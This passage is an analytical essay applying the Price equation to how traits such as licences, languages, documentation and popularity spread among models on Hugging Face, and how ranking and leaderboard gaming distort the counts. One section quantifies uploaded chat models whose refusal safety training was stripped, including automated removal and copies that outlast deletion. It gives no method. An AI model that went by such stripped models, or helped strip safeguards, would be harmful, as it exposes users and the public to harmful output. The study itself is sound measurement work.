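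The order runs only roughly from restrictive to permissive. MIT, one of the most permissive licences in use, comes before the Llama 3.3 licence, and GPL 3.0, which has more conditions than MIT, comes near the end. As a baseline for the percentages, Laufer and colleagues reason that random changes would fit an order only about half the time. But random changes would fit more often than that, because they chose the directions and the order after seeing the data, and a single change between two licences automatically agrees with its pair's direction. Even so, the order agrees with 132 of 140 pairs, which is too many for the method alone to explain.

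All of these figures concern the transmission term. Uploaders changed the licence in only 15 percent of links, so transmission bias cannot have moved the share of any licence, or group of licences, by more than 15 percentage points in one generation. If every change had been between a restrictive and a permissive licence, with 84 percent of them towards permissive, the term would be about (0.84 − 0.16) × 15, or 10 points. Changes within a group, such as MIT to Apache 2.0, add nothing to the term, so the real figure is probably lower.

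These results do not show whether permissively licensed models leave more children. Laufer and colleagues interpret the order as a response to pressures in the models' environment and suggest that developers' preference for openness outweighs their fear of legal enforcement. Such a preference could lead developers to choose permissive parents, which is selection, or to choose any parent and relabel the child, which is change in copying. The figures are evidence only of relabelling. Frequent relabelling could weaken selection for permissive licences, because developers who ignore a restrictive licence have less reason to avoid models that carry one.

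A researcher could measure the selection term by listing every model on the hub on a given date, with its licence, and counting the new children each one has over the following year. If a child is a merge, each parent could be credited with a fraction of it. The necessary tags and dates are public, though some parent links are missing.

The result would describe only new models, while the hub also contains their parents. In the table, 30 of the 60 models (ten parents and 50 children) are permissive, or 50 percent, compared with 52 percent of the children alone. Because models accumulate on a hub, its overall composition changes more slowly than that of each new generation.

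### Languages, tasks and documentation

A model can list several languages, so Laufer and colleagues allowed for partial changes. They measured change as the share of all languages listed by the parent or child that appear on only one of the two lists. If a parent lists languages A, B and C and its child lists B, C and D, two of the four languages appear on only one list, so the change is one half. They found that derivatives list far fewer languages than their parents and that changes run overwhelmingly towards English.

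The narrowing of language lists is clear, but the method of counting direction may exaggerate the movement towards English. It counts a change from every language the child dropped to every language on the child's list, and from every language on the parent's list to every language the child added. Suppose a parent lists ten languages, including English, and its child lists only English. This counts as nine changes towards English, even though the share of models that list English has not risen. In the Price equation, the transmission term for English is zero in this family, while each of the other nine languages loses a carrier. If the trait is instead "lists English and nothing else", the child has gained it and the term is positive. Researchers therefore have to define the trait before asking whether it spread.

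A shorter list also doesn't prove that the child has lost any languages. Someone who fine-tunes a multilingual model on English data may list only English, even if the result still writes good French. The annotators for *Economies of Open Intelligence* likewise recorded only the languages used to make a derivative, not those its base model had learned. If uploaders do the same, the tags will narrow with every generation even if the models' abilities don't. Testing parents and children on the same texts in each language would distinguish lost abilities from missing tags.

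Laufer and colleagues found that changes in task usually run from basic functions, such as filling in missing words or turning text into lists of numbers, through translation, text generation and summarisation, towards classification and reinforcement learning. They suggest, only as a hypothesis, that this order follows the stages of building an AI system, from general training to specialised use. This is plausible because developers often publish a model that fills in missing words so that others can turn it into a classifier. Selection may strongly favour such models because they are useful starting points, even as their own task becomes less common among their descendants.

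Model card length is a numerical trait that measures documentation. Among linked pairs in which both models have a card, the child's card is about 5,000 characters shorter than its parent's and roughly half as long. This implies averages of about 10,000 characters for parents and 5,000 for children. Laufer and colleagues conclude that documentation becomes sparser over the generations.

The same figures allow a rough estimate of selection. An average over parent–child pairs counts each parent once for every child, so the parents' average of 10,000 characters corresponds to E(*wz*)/*w̄*. Subtracting the mean for all cards on the hub, about 3,600 characters, gives a selection term of about +6,400. The transmission term is about −5,000. These estimates are crude, partly because the mean for all cards includes the children's own cards and partly because a few cards are extremely long. But they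 suggest that models with long cards have more children and that the children's cards are shorter than their parents', so the two terms work in opposite directions.

Models with long cards leave more children, but writing a longer card would not necessarily bring a model more children. Large companies write long cards, and they also have famous and capable models. Glymour (2026) criticises causal readings of the Price equation because a hidden common cause can make it impossible to estimate a trait's effect on reproduction. The covariance still measures selection in Price's sense, which does not depend on the cause.

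### New base models and chance

The Price equation assumes that every child has a parent in the first set, but many new models on a hub have none. Publishing a base model trained from random weights affects the population like the arrival of an animal from another island. *Generalization of the Price Equation for Evolutionary Change* (Kerr and Godfrey-Smith, 2009) extends the equation to cover migration, and *Foundations of Ecological and Evolutionary Change* describes a simpler version in which some descendants have no ancestors in the population.

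Let *m* be the share of new models that are base models, and *z*ₘ their average trait. The change is then

Δ*z̄* = (1 − *m*)(selection term + transmission term) + *m*(*z*ₘ − *z̄*).

Suppose 40 percent of parents have permissive licences, as do 40 of their 100 children, and both terms are zero. If companies also release 25 new base models, all with permissive licences, then 65 of the 125 new models have permissive licences. The share again rises from 40 to 52 percent, but without selection or relabelling.

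Biologists can usually treat mutation as a weak force, but *Evolution with Stochastic Fitness and Stochastic Migration* points out that migration rates in nature can be very high. The migration rate on model hubs is uncertain because many models lack parent tags. Base models make up 9 percent of the linked network that Wei and colleagues built, but about 70 percent of the models in their snapshot had no usable parent link. A fine-tune whose uploader left the parent field empty looks like a new base model. If uploaders who omit the parent also tend to choose permissive licences, the calculation will count their models as permissive immigrants.

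The patterns that Laufer and colleagues found may depend on immigration, the arrival of new base models. If changes of task run almost entirely in one direction, models that fill in missing words should become rarer among derivatives with each generation, but new base models can replenish them. Similarly, each new release under a Gemma or Llama licence adds restrictively licensed parents whose children uploaders can relabel with permissive licences. This relabelling can therefore continue for years without the hub as a whole becoming more permissive.

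Chance can also produce a covariance when a trait has no effect on reproduction. Take the ten parents again, four of them with permissive licences. Suppose nine parents have one child each and the tenth, picked at random, has 41. There is a 40 percent chance that this parent has a permissive licence, in which case 44 of the 50 children, or 88 percent, will be permissive. There is a 60 percent chance that it has a restrictive one, in which case only four children, or 8 percent, will be permissive. The expected share is 0.4 × 88 + 0.6 × 8 = 40 percent, the same as among the parents, but both possible outcomes are far from it. This is random drift, which differs from the directed changes between licences that Laufer and colleagues call drifts.

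Gardner describes the usual theoretical solution, which defines selection by the average number of children each parent would have across all possible outcomes, but a hub records only the outcome that occurred. Researchers can estimate how large an effect chance might have by shuffling the licences among developers many times and recalculating the covariance each time. If the real covariance is no larger than most of the shuffled ones, random drift is enough to explain it. The effect of chance can be large on a hub because a few models have most of the fine-tunes.

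### Shares of downloads over time

*Economies of Open Intelligence* tracks traits by calendar year in 2,875 heavily downloaded models. The table gives the percentage of downloads that went to models with each trait.

| Property | Up to 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantized | 0.0 | 1.1 | 3.8 | 12.2 |
| Merged | 0.0 | 3.8 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Training data disclosed and available | 79.3 | 58.5 | 53.5 | 39.8 |
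| Open-use licence | 81.4 | 54.1 | 58.3 | 55.1 |
| No documented licence | 17.3 | 29.5 | 27.7 | 31.2 |

Compared with all earlier years together, the share for quantized models in 2025 was 5.3 times as high, and the share for merged models was 0.6 times as high. These ratios do not measure selection. If *d* is a model's number of downloads, the share of downloads that go to models with a trait is

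*z̄* + Cov(*d*, *z*)/*d̄*,

where *z̄* is the share of models that have it. The expression resembles the first part of the Price equation, but it involves no parents or children. A rise can mean that uploaders published more models with the trait or that users came to prefer them. For instance, quantized models would go from 3.8 to 12.2 percent of downloads if they went from 38 to 122 of every 1,000 models, with the same average downloads as other models throughout. The same rise would occur if they remained at 38 per 1,000 but came to have 3.5 times as many downloads each as other models.

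Quantization cannot have spread by inheritance, because quantized models almost never have derivatives. Nearly every one is a new conversion of a full-precision parent, so the trait arises again each time through the transmission term. If success is measured by the number of derivatives, selection works against quantization. Users' demand for small files may well drive the growth, but through new conversions rather than descendants of existing ones.

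Merged models' share of downloads could have fallen from 3.8 to 1.3 percent without any drop in their own downloads, if downloads of other models tripled. The 3.8 percent figure, from 2023, was also the peak, and the share hardly changed between 2024 and 2025.

Much of the fall in disclosed training data, from 79 to 40 percent, probably came from new base models. Up to 2022, text encoders such as BERT, which turn text into numbers for search or classification, received 77 percent of downloads. By 2025 they received 33 percent, as users moved to image generators and chat models from other developers. Some of the fall could also come from transmission, if people who fine-tune a well-documented model do not disclose their own data. Researchers cannot use the yearly totals to separate these causes. They would need to calculate the shares for base models and derivatives separately and compare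 each derivative with its parent.

Open-use licences fell from 81 to 55 percent of downloads, while Laufer and colleagues found that uploaders tend to relabel models with more permissive licences. Both can be true because companies released popular base models under their own more restrictive licences, and people then relabelled some of the derivatives. Missing information also accounts for part of the fall, since models without a documented licence nearly doubled their share of downloads. Among models with a documented licence, the open-use share fell less, from 98 to 80 percent. Nearly all of the fall in the table had happened by 2023. The researchers had to use the licence each model carried when they collected the data, so a developer who changed a licence in 2025 may have altered the figures for earlier years.

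### Models with safety training removed

Some uploaders publish versions of chat models without the safety training that makes them refuse harmful requests. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts these versions on Hugging Face from January 2024 to early March 2026. It identifies 3,471 originals, in which someone had deliberately removed the training, and 8,164 repackaged copies, about 2.4 per original. Producers published about 89 originals a month in the first 22 months and about 338 a month in the last four and a half, after automation made them much easier to produce.

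The rise in monthly output counts toward the transmission term. A model scores 1 if its safety training has been removed and 0 if it is intact. When someone removes the safety training from an intact model and publishes the result, the parent scores 0 and the child scores 1. Automation makes this removal easier, so more children gain the trait, even if the models that already had it are no more successful as parents than before.

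Automation probably does not explain the whole rise. Automated production supplied none of the originals in October 2025, 55.5 percent in November and 54 percent in the first months of 2026. That leaves roughly 150 a month from other methods, still well above the earlier average of 89. Either output was already growing or some of the other originals were automated too, which is possible because about a fifth of all the records do not indicate the method.

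Turning the monthly count into a transmission term requires dividing it by the number of derivatives people made that month from models of the same kind, which 10a Labs did not count. If that number also grew 3.8-fold, the term did not change. The whole hub gained about 76,000 models a month in the first seven months of 2026, so 338 would be less than half a percent of new models. But that total includes many other kinds of model, such as image generators and speech recognisers, so the share among derivatives of chat models is probably higher, by an unknown amount.

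This term also omits two counts. Some originals may descend from models that already lacked safety training, in which case they inherited the trait and should not count as gains. People may also restore refusals through further training, and these losses of the trait must be subtracted.

The repackaged copies are relevant to selection because they are children of models that have the trait. Whether 2.4 copies per original is an advantage depends on the average for comparable fine-tunes with intact safety training. If that average is also 2.4, there is no selection on the trait among copies. If it is 1.2, models without safety training have twice as many copies as ordinary models, and if it is 4.8, they have half as many.

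The number of copies per original also varies widely. One producer's 192 originals had about 1,800 copies, or more than nine each, while the other originals averaged about two. Three accounts made 52 percent of all the copies. How often these models are copied therefore depends heavily on a few repackagers, who may treat ordinary models the same way. Because quantized copies seldom have derivatives, even a clear advantage in copies would do little to spread the trait to later generations. Copies can still help a model survive because, as 10a Labs point out, deleting an original does not remove the copies that other accounts have published.

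The counting method adds further uncertainty. The census began with keyword searches, which miss models whose names and descriptions do not mention the removal. A language model then sorted 17,727 candidates and rejected 30 percent as irrelevant, and nobody checked its accuracy against human judgements. The 2.4 figure is total copies divided by total originals, so it will be too high if the search found the copies of some models but missed the originals.

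A matched comparison would provide the missing figure for selection. For each original, a researcher could find an ordinary fine-tune of the same base model, of the same size and from the same month, and count the copies and fine-tunes made from each over the next 90 days. Tags and dates are enough to find most of the pairs. The researcher would also have to test how often each model refuses requests, because a model labeled as having its safety training removed may not behave differently.

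## How ranking and visibility distort the counts

One of two models with the same size, age and parent may have more derivatives because more people came across it. Such differences in exposure make counts of downloads, likes and derivatives depend more on chance. They also bias a comparison of traits if models with one trait tend to be more visible, as a large company's models usually are.

### How people find models

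The hub's main list of models opens in trending order. Hugging Face's *Model(s) Release Checklist*, a guide for uploaders, says that visits and likes move a model up the trending section, "bringing even more visibility", but it does not give the formula. When a user asked for it in the forum thread *What Factors Determine the "Trending" Sort on Hugging Face Models?*, the only reply was that it was probably not public. The score can't be a lifetime total, because in a June 2026 copy of the list, DeepSeek-R1, with about 13,400 likes, ranked directly below a Microsoft model that had 15 likes and had been updated that day.

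The list had 100 pages of 30 models each, so a visitor could browse about 3,000 models, or 0.1 percent of the 2,977,069 on the hub. To find the rest, people have to search by name, filter by tags such as task and language, or choose a different order. The other orders include likes and downloads, according to a user in the forum thread *Models page*, so models with high counts rank high when people sort by those counts. A model is also harder to find if its uploader leaves out the task tag.

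Some accounts also have a "verified" badge, which Hugging Face's *Advanced Security* describes as a paid-plan feature for organisations with a verified web domain. The badge may attract users, although it is evidence of who runs the account and not of how good its models are. A hobbyist with an equally good model is unlikely to have one.

A model's page links to its recorded derivatives, so the children of a popular model can get visitors from their parent's page. This complicates any test of whether reproductive success is inherited, since prolific models may have prolific children because of these visitors rather than anything in the weights.

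The hub's lists account for only part of a model's exposure. According to the checklist, most users discover models through social media, chat channels or newsletters. A company with a million followers therefore has an advantage before its model appears in any list.

### How two equal models end far apart

Suppose two equally good models, A and B, start with one download each, and each new user picks a model with a probability equal to its share of the downloads so far. The first user is equally likely to pick either. If the choice is A, then A has two of the three downloads, and the second user picks it with probability 2/3. If the second user does so, the third picks it with probability 3/4. The chance that all three users pick the same model is

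2 × (1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4) = 1/2,

compared with 1/4 if each of them had tossed a coin.

After 100 users, every split of the new downloads from 100–0 to 0–100 is equally likely. One model has at least 75 of the 100 downloads in 52 of these 101 splits, so a split this lopsided is slightly more likely than not. If each user had chosen by coin toss, its chance would be less than one in a million.

The range of outcomes does not narrow as more people arrive. After a million users, A's share is still as likely to be near 5 or 95 percent as near 50. A very large count can be weak evidence that a model is good, because later users mostly repeated earlier users' choices.

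A ranked list can have a similar effect even if nobody looks at the counts. Suppose the list puts the model with more downloads first, and 80 percent of users take whichever model is first. Once A has a clear lead, it gets about 800 of the next 1,000 downloads. Even if B is better and 35 percent of users pick it from second place, B gets only about 350 and stays second.

If A has a permissive licence and B a restrictive one, A's lead will look like an advantage of permissive licences, even if no user read either licence. Over many pairs of models, such accidents tend to cancel out if early leads are unrelated to the licence, but not if the companies that choose permissive licences also have more followers.

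### Experiments with visible popularity

Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) ran the classic test of this process in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. They set up a website called Music Lab, where 14,341 participants, mostly recruited from a website for teenagers, could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. One group saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers randomly assigned the others to eight "worlds", where they also saw how many earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. All the counts started at zero. The worlds had the same songs and similar participants, so any large difference between them had to come from early choices influencing later ones.

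The researchers ran the experiment twice. The first time, each participant saw the songs in a grid in random order. The second time, participants in the eight worlds saw them in a single column with the most downloaded song at the top, much like a hub's list sorted by downloads.

In both versions, downloads were more unequal in each of the eight worlds than in the group without counts. A song's share of downloads also differed more between worlds than between random halves of that group. Both effects were larger in the second version, which suggests that sorting songs by popularity adds to the effect of displaying the counts.

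Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its share of downloads in the group that saw no download counts. Higher-quality songs did better on average in the eight worlds. The best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible.

A follow-up with 12,207 participants, *Leading the Herd Astray*, inverted the songs' displayed popularity, so that unpopular songs appeared popular. For most songs the false popularity became real over time, but the inversion did not become real for the market as a whole, so participants' own preferences evidently still had some influence.

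A model hub has only one history, so researchers cannot see how Qwen or Llama would have done in another. Social influence may also affect models more or less than it affected songs in Music Lab. It may be weaker because developers can test a model on their own task, while liking a song is largely a matter of taste. But Salganik and colleagues expected social influence to be far stronger in real markets, which have advertising and media attention, than in their experiment, where participants could take part only once and could not share opinions.

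Two experiments with software found no such effect. In the first, described in *Social Proof is in the Pudding*, Shen and Sood (2026) bought stars, the equivalent of likes on the code-sharing site GitHub, for a random set of new Python packages. They detected no effect on downloads or on other activity, such as copying the code or proposing changes. In the second, they manipulated packages' download counts and again found no effect.

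These results are more relevant to the hub than Music Lab's, because the users were choosing tools. But a developer has to find a package before seeing its stars, whereas Music Lab showed every participant all 48 songs. If few people came across the new packages, extra stars could not have influenced many choices. The experiments are therefore good evidence against a large effect of the counts alone, but weaker evidence about ranked lists.

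### Whether popular models are better

In *Discovering Hidden Gems in Model Repositories*, Kahana, Horwitz and Hoshen (2026) tested whether users reliably find the best models, using the families of four base models. If users did, popularity would be a fair measure of quality and exposure would matter little. From each family, the researchers took the 300 most popular fine-tunes and 100 random ones, and did the same for adapters where enough existed. Many of the models failed to run, which left 1,208 fine-tunes and 818 adapters. The researchers gave each remaining model 500 questions in each of five areas, including school mathematics, programming and common-sense reasoning.

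The researchers call a model a hidden gem if it is outside the top 1 percent of its family by downloads, inside the top 1 percent by score, and better than all the most downloaded models. They found one in every family for every area and for the combined score. In the Llama-3.1-8B family, a rarely downloaded model scored 96.0 percent in mathematics, compared with 83.2 percent for the best of the popular versions, and cost the same to run.

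That model is Nvidia's official fine-tune of Llama for mathematics, and its card includes results on the same test, so neither an obscure developer nor poor documentation explains its few downloads. It may have few users because most people want a general model. Only two of the 24 gems, including this one, had documentation with relevant performance results, and 19 had no performance results at all, so a user who relied on model cards would have missed nearly all of the gems.

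Some of the other gems may just have been lucky. On a 500-question test, a model that would answer 70 percent correctly in the long run can easily score 4 points higher or lower. Picking the highest of several hundred scores favours models that got lucky. In the Qwen2.5-7B family, the overall gem beat the popular version by 0.8 points, or 20 questions out of 2,500, which chance could explain. The gap in mathematics for Llama was 64 questions out of 500, which is far too large to be explained by chance.

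The same data also show that the popular versions are much better than most alternatives. The table gives the combined score in percent.

| Family | Average model | Best popular version | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 58.8 | 71.6 | 73.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.9 | 78.3 | 79.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 43.1 | 55.6 | 69.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.1 | 71.3 | 74.7 |

In the Llama family, choosing the best popular version instead of a random model gained 11.2 points out of a possible 14.6. In the Qwen2.5-7B family, it gained 18.4 out of 19.2. Mistral is the exception, with less than half of the possible gain. Kahana and colleagues conclude that their findings refute the hypothesis that users converge on the best models. The findings do refute it in that strict form, but popularity still separates good models from poor ones in these families.

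*Model Hubs and Beyond* (Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues, 2025) found a weaker relationship. The researchers tested the 500 most downloaded models for sentiment analysis, which classify a text as positive, negative or neutral. The correlation between download rank and performance rank ranged from 0.09 to 0.27, depending on the texts. It was also 0.27 on 1,000 Reddit comments that the researchers had collected and four students had labelled.

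They then fine-tuned all the models on the same data and tested them again. The correlation turned slightly negative on most of the texts and stayed positive only on the hardest ones, where it was at most 0.21. This second test is more relevant to reproductive success, because a developer choosing a model to fine-tune cares how well it will perform after more training. By that measure, the more popular sentiment models were hardly better than the less popular ones.

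The low correlations have two other possible causes. First, the 100 most popular models had over 99.99 percent of all downloads, so the order of the other 400 depended on very small counts. Second, the tests may not match what people use the models for. The researchers' main example of a popular model that performs poorly is german-sentiment-bert, which ranked 12th by downloads but 266th on a set of easy English tweets. The model probably has many downloads because German speakers need it, and a test in English does not measure how well it serves them.

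### Long model cards

In data that Wu and colleagues collected in 2026, the length of the model card was the best single predictor of popularity. The median card had 451 words among the top tenth of models by downloads and 234 among the bottom four-fifths. When models were ranked by likes, the medians were 483 and 240 words.

The researchers also trained a program to predict which models were popular from 26 features, including model size, code examples and links to papers. It scored a popular model above an unpopular one 86 percent of the time when popularity was measured by downloads and 85 percent when it was measured by likes. The researchers then shuffled one feature at a time among the models to see how much worse the predictions became. Shuffling the length of the model card worsened them most for both downloads and likes.

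Kadasi and colleagues found a similar pattern among sentiment models. The completeness of a model's card correlated much more strongly with its rank by downloads (0.62) than with its performance (0.02 to 0.23).

A good model card could attract users by explaining how to run the model, and its tags help people find the model in searches. Popularity could also lead to better cards, because developers of popular models have more reason to improve their cards and more users asking them to. Wu and colleagues state that their results are not causal and that they did not fully control for contributors' reputation. However, their program worked within separate groups, such as models from companies and models from individuals, so the type of contributor alone cannot explain its success.

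The hub keeps earlier versions of each card, so a researcher could measure every card as it was on the day of release and check whether its length predicts later growth. This would help establish the direction of the effect, because it excludes any text that developers added after their models became popular. The developer's reputation would still be a problem, since it exists before the release.

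### Reasons to choose a familiar model

Users may have good reasons to choose a well-known model over one with a higher score. Kadasi and colleagues mention ease of integration, familiarity and compatibility. A company that builds a product on a model also needs to know that its software will keep supporting the model and that somebody will fix problems. A file from an unknown account may contain harmful code, and a high score on five tests does not rule out bad behaviour elsewhere.

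Searching for a better model also takes work. Kahana and colleagues developed a method that gives all the models a few questions, drops all but 100 and gives the remaining ones more questions in each round. With an average of 50 questions per model, the model it chose from the Llama family ranked third on average. The method is efficient, but a user would still have to download and run 617 models to gain about two points over the best popular version, and few would bother. Hugging Face could run such a search once for everyone, and model pages can already display test results, including ones that other users submit.

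Popularity can make a model more useful. When thousands of people use a model, they write guides, report errors and adapt other software to it. An early lead gained by chance may then become a real advantage, and later users are right to take it into account.

The effect of this advantage on selection depends on how much of it a derivative inherits. A stranger's fine-tune of Llama usually works with the same software because it has the same design, but it lacks Meta's reputation and support. People who choose parents mainly for compatibility can therefore favour a trait that continues down the lineage. A parent chosen for its developer's name leaves many children, but most of them lack the advantage that made it successful.

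### The same weights under different accounts

When several accounts on a hub publish exactly the same weights, any difference in success between the copies must come from something other than the weights, such as the account, the name, the card or the date.

Suppose that the logarithm of a copy's downloads is the sum of a part due to the weights and a part due to exposure, and that the two parts are unrelated. If the copies' exposures are also unrelated to each other, the correlation between copies of the same model is

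*r* = Var(weights) / [Var(weights) + Var(exposure)].

If *r* is 0.3, the weights account for 30 percent of the variation in log downloads. Exposure, defined broadly as everything that differs between copies, accounts for the other 70 percent.

Researchers could find existing copies by comparing the fingerprints that the hub computes for large files. But people tend to re-upload popular models, so the copies are not a random sample. Some people re-upload a model because the original requires permission to download. The copy is then easier to get, which is a separate advantage. Copies may also compete for downloads, because a user who has one doesn't need the other. This would lower the correlation even if the weights strongly affected success.

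Several repackagers often convert the same model to the same format at the same precision, so a researcher can compare near-identical versions from an account with a large following and one without. Because the conversion settings can differ, the researcher would have to check that the files behave alike. The comparison would measure downloads and not reproduction, because quantizations seldom have derivatives.

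A researcher could run an experiment by publishing each of several hundred new fine-tunes twice, with equivalent cards and from accounts of the same age, and announcing one randomly chosen copy of each on social media. Comparing the announced and unannounced copies would measure the effect of the announcement. Kahana and colleagues report that over 90 percent of models get no more than 15 downloads a month, so most copies would have very few downloads and the experiment would need many models. It would also need the hub's permission to add hundreds of duplicates. No one appears to have published such an experiment or a systematic comparison of existing copies.

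### Before and after a change in visibility

A researcher could also follow models as they enter the trending list. Public archives record the list daily, with each model's rank, its likes over the past week and its downloads over the past month. Simply comparing a model's downloads before and after it enters the list would overstate the list's effect, because the model is already attracting attention when it enters. Its downloads might have risen anyway, perhaps because of the same news article that brought the likes.

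A better comparison is between models on either side of a page break. Each page lists 30 models, and those in positions 30 and 31 have almost the same score, but only the model in position 30 is on the first page. Suppose that models in positions 26 to 30 gain an average of 50 likes the next day and those in positions 31 to 35 gain 42, a difference of 8. If neighbouring groups of five elsewhere in the list differ by about 3, the page break accounts for the other 5. Ranks can change during the day, so this comparison would need more frequent records than the daily archives provide. It would also measure the value of being on the first page only for models near the end of that page.

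Changes to the website offer another way to measure the effect of visibility. According to Hugging Face's *Changelog* (2026), the hub added a "Base only" switch on 28 May that hides all fine-tunes, adapters, merges and quantizations from the list. If many visitors use it, derivatives should gain fewer likes relative to base models after that date. A filter for models that fit the user's hardware followed on 30 June and may have helped small models and quantizations. Both filters are off by default, so their effects could be too small to see, and a major release in the same week could hide them.

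A website fault in June 2026 may be more informative. Users in the thread *Models page* reported that the filters and sorting menu had stopped working for days, although typing the settings into the web address still worked. If people rely on these tools to find little-known models, those models should have gained fewer likes during the fault, while models that people reach through outside links should have been less affected. Likes would be a better measure than downloads, partly because automated requests continue whatever the website displays and some models' all-time download totals were falling that month. No study of the trending list or of these changes seems to have been published.

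### Random ranking by the hub

Hugging Face could measure the effect of ranking directly by randomizing the order of models for some visitors. If the same model gets five times as many clicks in first place as in tenth, the difference is due to its position.

The company could then correct the counts for position. Suppose the experiment shows that 60 percent of visitors notice the first model in the list and 12 percent notice the tenth. Model A, in first place, gets 30 clicks from 1,000 visitors, and model B, in tenth place, gets 9. About 600 people noticed A and about 120 noticed B, so the click rate among people who noticed the model is 30/600, or 5 percent, for A and 9/120, or 7.5 percent, for B. B is more attractive to the people who notice it, although A has more than three times as many clicks.

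Showing visitors different orders measures the effect on clicks rather than on derivatives, and all visitors still see the same likes and downloads. To measure the lasting effect of early exposure, the hub would have to randomise models instead of visitors. It could give a randomly chosen half of 2,000 new models a higher position for their first week, then count the fine-tunes of all 2,000 a year later. Even that might be too few models, because most have no derivatives and a few have hundreds. The hub could also copy Music Lab and divide its users into groups that each see only their own group's counts, but the groups would not stay separate for long because users talk to one another on social media.

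Search engines and online shops often test different rankings on their visitors. Hugging Face does not appear to have published such a test for models, and outsiders cannot run one without its help. Ranking models at random would not randomise their traits, so differences between developers would still affect any comparison of licences.

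## Leaderboard gaming and faked popularity

A model leaderboard is a public ranking of models by their results on a set of tasks. People commonly use one to find the best model for a purpose, according to Hugging Face's *Leaderboards documentation*. A high rank can lead more people to download a model or build derivatives from it. This gives uploaders a reason to raise a model's score without improving the model, which makes the score a misleading measure of its traits. Some people also fake downloads and likes, which distorts measurements of a model's reproductive success.

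### The Open LLM Leaderboard

Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard ranked open-weight language models from 2023 to early 2025. A team at the company started it after trying to compare published models and finding that developers had often tested models under conditions that favoured their own. The team asked every model the same questions in the same order, and anyone could submit a model. By June 2024 the leaderboard had evaluated more than 7,500 models and had about 300,000 users a month, according to Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*.

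The leaderboard ranked models by their average score on six public tests, which *Language Models are Super Mario* (2023) lists. They included GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, and TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions. Because the questions and answers were public, they could end up in developers' fine-tuning data, which is known as contamination.

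Merging suited the leaderboard because an uploader could quickly make many versions and see which scored best. Some of the top models came from more than 20 successive steps of fine-tuning or merging. *ConStat* (2024) estimated that contamination had raised the scores of each of the three highest-ranked models with 7 billion weights by more than 10 percentage points on GSM8K and two other tests, compared with what similar tests would predict. One of the leaderboard's maintainers, clefourrier, wrote that they had added labels for merges but put discussions of contamination on hold while they finished other software.

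In June 2024, Hugging Face replaced all six tests. The best models had reached human level on three of the old ones, others showed signs of contamination, and some contained errors. The new tests were harder, and people had to request access to the questions in one of them, GPQA, which made leaks less likely. Some models that had done well on GSM8K scored almost zero on the new mathematics test. Memorisation of the old answers could explain this, but the new test was also much harder and required answers in a strict format.

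In February 2025, Hugging Face rescored 3,751 models because its software had rejected some correct mathematical answers over their format, according to tairc's *Benchmark Leaderboards Need Footnotes, Not Just Rankings*. The average score on the mathematics test rose by 4.66 points, and some models moved more than 200 places in the overall ranking, although the models themselves had not changed.

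On 14 March 2025, burtenshaw announced on the hub that the leaderboard was "completed, retired, dead" and recommended several others. By then it had evaluated more than 11,000 models, according to Hugging Face's *OpenEvals*. One user replied that the recommended leaderboards covered only the large providers' models, so people who trained their own no longer had anywhere to compare them.

### Selective submission to Chatbot Arena

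Chatbot Arena, the first leaderboard on burtenshaw's list, ranks models by people's votes. A visitor enters a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. The site turns these votes into scores, and a model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64 percent of the votes between them. There are no fixed answers to memorise, but in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found other ways to gain an advantage. They analysed 2 million votes on 243 models from 42 developers. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

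They found that some developers tested many versions privately and published only the score of the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4 in April 2025. The best of several measured scores is usually partly due to luck. If the scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation *σ*, the expected gain from choosing the best of *N* is

gain = *c*ₙ*σ*,

where *c*ₙ is about 0.56 for two versions, 1.54 for ten, 1.87 for twenty and 2.25 for fifty.

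To test this on the real site, Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

LMArena, which runs the site, disputed much of the study in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It correctly attributed the gap between the two identical copies to noise, since their margins of error overlap, but a developer can exploit that noise by publishing only the better score. LMArena's stronger argument is that the advantage fades as new votes arrive after release. It estimated a gain of only 11 points from 50 versions with 3,000 votes.

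The formula helps explain why the estimates differ so much. One of Singh and colleagues' simulations gives a gain of about 100 points from ten versions, and another gives about 50 points from twenty. For gains that large, the versions' scores would need standard deviations of about 65 and 27 points, whereas the operators' estimate implies about 5. Random error alone produces a standard deviation of roughly 5 after 3,000 votes, so the operators' figure is consistent with versions that voters like equally. If voters do prefer some versions, the gain can be larger and will not fade as votes accumulate. The operators consider it legitimate to choose the preferred version, because testing helps developers find their best model. But that version may not be better at anything else.

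Developers who chose Llama 4 for its original leaderboard score built their own models on a different model from the one that earned it. The leaderboard's operators said that Meta had entered "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). They then added the downloadable version from Hugging Face as a separate entry. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later said that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different tests, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

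Singh and colleagues also found that frequent testing gives developers more of the site's prompts to train on. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the data. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a fine-tuning mixture from zero to 70 percent, a model's win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, with limited benefit on other tasks. The operators replied that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge, so the result does not show that votes on the site would change as much.

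The site, now called Arena, has adopted some of the study's recommendations. Its policy as of October 2026, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, provides for a public list of retired models and marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after release. Developers can still test several versions and withdraw them, with no fixed limit on the number. Arena also earns money from companies it ranks, through a paid evaluation service for AI developers and other companies. The service had reached annualised revenue of 100 million dollars by June 2026, according to Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*.

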